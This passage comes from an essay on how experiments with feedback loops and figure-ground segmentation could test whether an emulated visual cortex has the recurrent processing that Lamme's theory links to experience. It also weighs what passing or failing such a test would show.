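A model can even resemble V1 without any training on neural data. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* describes an algorithm that alternates between estimating the features in an image and dividing the image into segments. Its simulated neurons respond strongly at first, then fire less and vary less from trial to trial, as V1 neurons do. The algorithm uses recurrence, so it might qualify on the functional reading. But it gets its image features from an artificial network trained to classify photographs, and its steps have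 no fixed length in milliseconds. The resemblance is evidence about what V1 might be computing, but not about which connections produce V1's responses.

Feedback can also be present without forming a loop, as in the mouse V1 model from *Local connections among excitatory neurons*, where the signals from higher areas are random spike trains. Cutting these signals would still change V1's activity, so the protocol also needs a test of whether disturbing V1 changes the feedback it receives a few milliseconds later.

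### Failing with the right feedback

An emulation might organise scenes through working feedback loops and still fail a test for extra firing, because it represents figures in some other way. This happens in the first layer of Supèr and Romeo's model. Without feedback, neurons in that layer fire 46 spikes per second for both figure and background. With feedback, they fire 23 for the figure and 50 for the background. An experimenter who expected the figure to produce extra firing there would find that it produced less, and might conclude that the feedback was faulty, although it strengthens the figure signal in the next layer.

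An experimenter could train a classifier to tell figure from background using all of V1's activity, including spike timing, and then check whether its accuracy falls when the feedback stops. But the classifier might pick up a difference that the emulation never uses. To rule that out, the experimenter could erase the difference from V1's output and see whether the higher areas still locate the figure.

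The expected results also come from a few species looking at a few kinds of picture. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice and primates differ greatly in how well they detect figures from texture and motion, so an emulated mouse cortex that did badly on a difficult texture might be accurate. Nobody has recorded human V1 using matched textures, cuts and drugs together, so the standard for an emulated human cortex would be partly a guess based on monkey data. An emulation could have loops that organise faces or moving objects but respond weakly to a square made of lines.

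### What would a passed test establish?

The most modest conclusion, that the emulation matches cortex, depends on its success with these pictures and disturbances carrying over to others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain emulation has no standard evaluation criteria, and they recommend testing behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of activity. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a laboratory should report both whether the emulation passed and how closely it matched the recordings.

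Whether the test results show that the emulation has the recurrence the theory names depends on which kind of recurrence counts. On the functional reading, cutting the feedback and checking for a closed loop provide good evidence, provided that separating figures from backgrounds is the right sort of organisation. On the causal-structure reading, someone would also have to inspect the hardware, because an emulation unrolled into a separate copy for each time step would give the same results if the experimenter made each change in every copy. On the stronger biological reading, no software could qualify, whatever its results.

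To conclude that the emulation has experiences, we also need the premises that such recurrence is sufficient for experience and that the emulation meets the background conditions. The protocol can't support the first premise, because its standards come from animals whose experience researchers could judge only by behaviour. Passing the protocol also wouldn't favour Lamme's theory over its rivals. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025) describes a model of loops between the thalamus and cortex, and notes that its results fit the workspace theory, higher-order theory and integrated information theory as well as recurrent processing theory.

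The illustrative figures for an isolated visual cortex gave a 5% chance that it sees if its feedback works properly. Suppose the emulation can't see without working feedback, and a laboratory is only 50% sure that the feedback works. The chance that it sees is then 2.5%. If a perfectly reliable test showed that the feedback works, the chance would rise to 5%. Repeating the test couldn't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the theory and the background conditions.

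A failed test could change the estimate more than a passed one, because the evidence that visual experience requires recurrence is better than the evidence that local recurrence is enough. If the late difference never appeared, the classifier found nothing in its place, and cutting the feedback changed nothing on any kind of picture, the laboratory would have a fairly good reason to think the emulation did not see.
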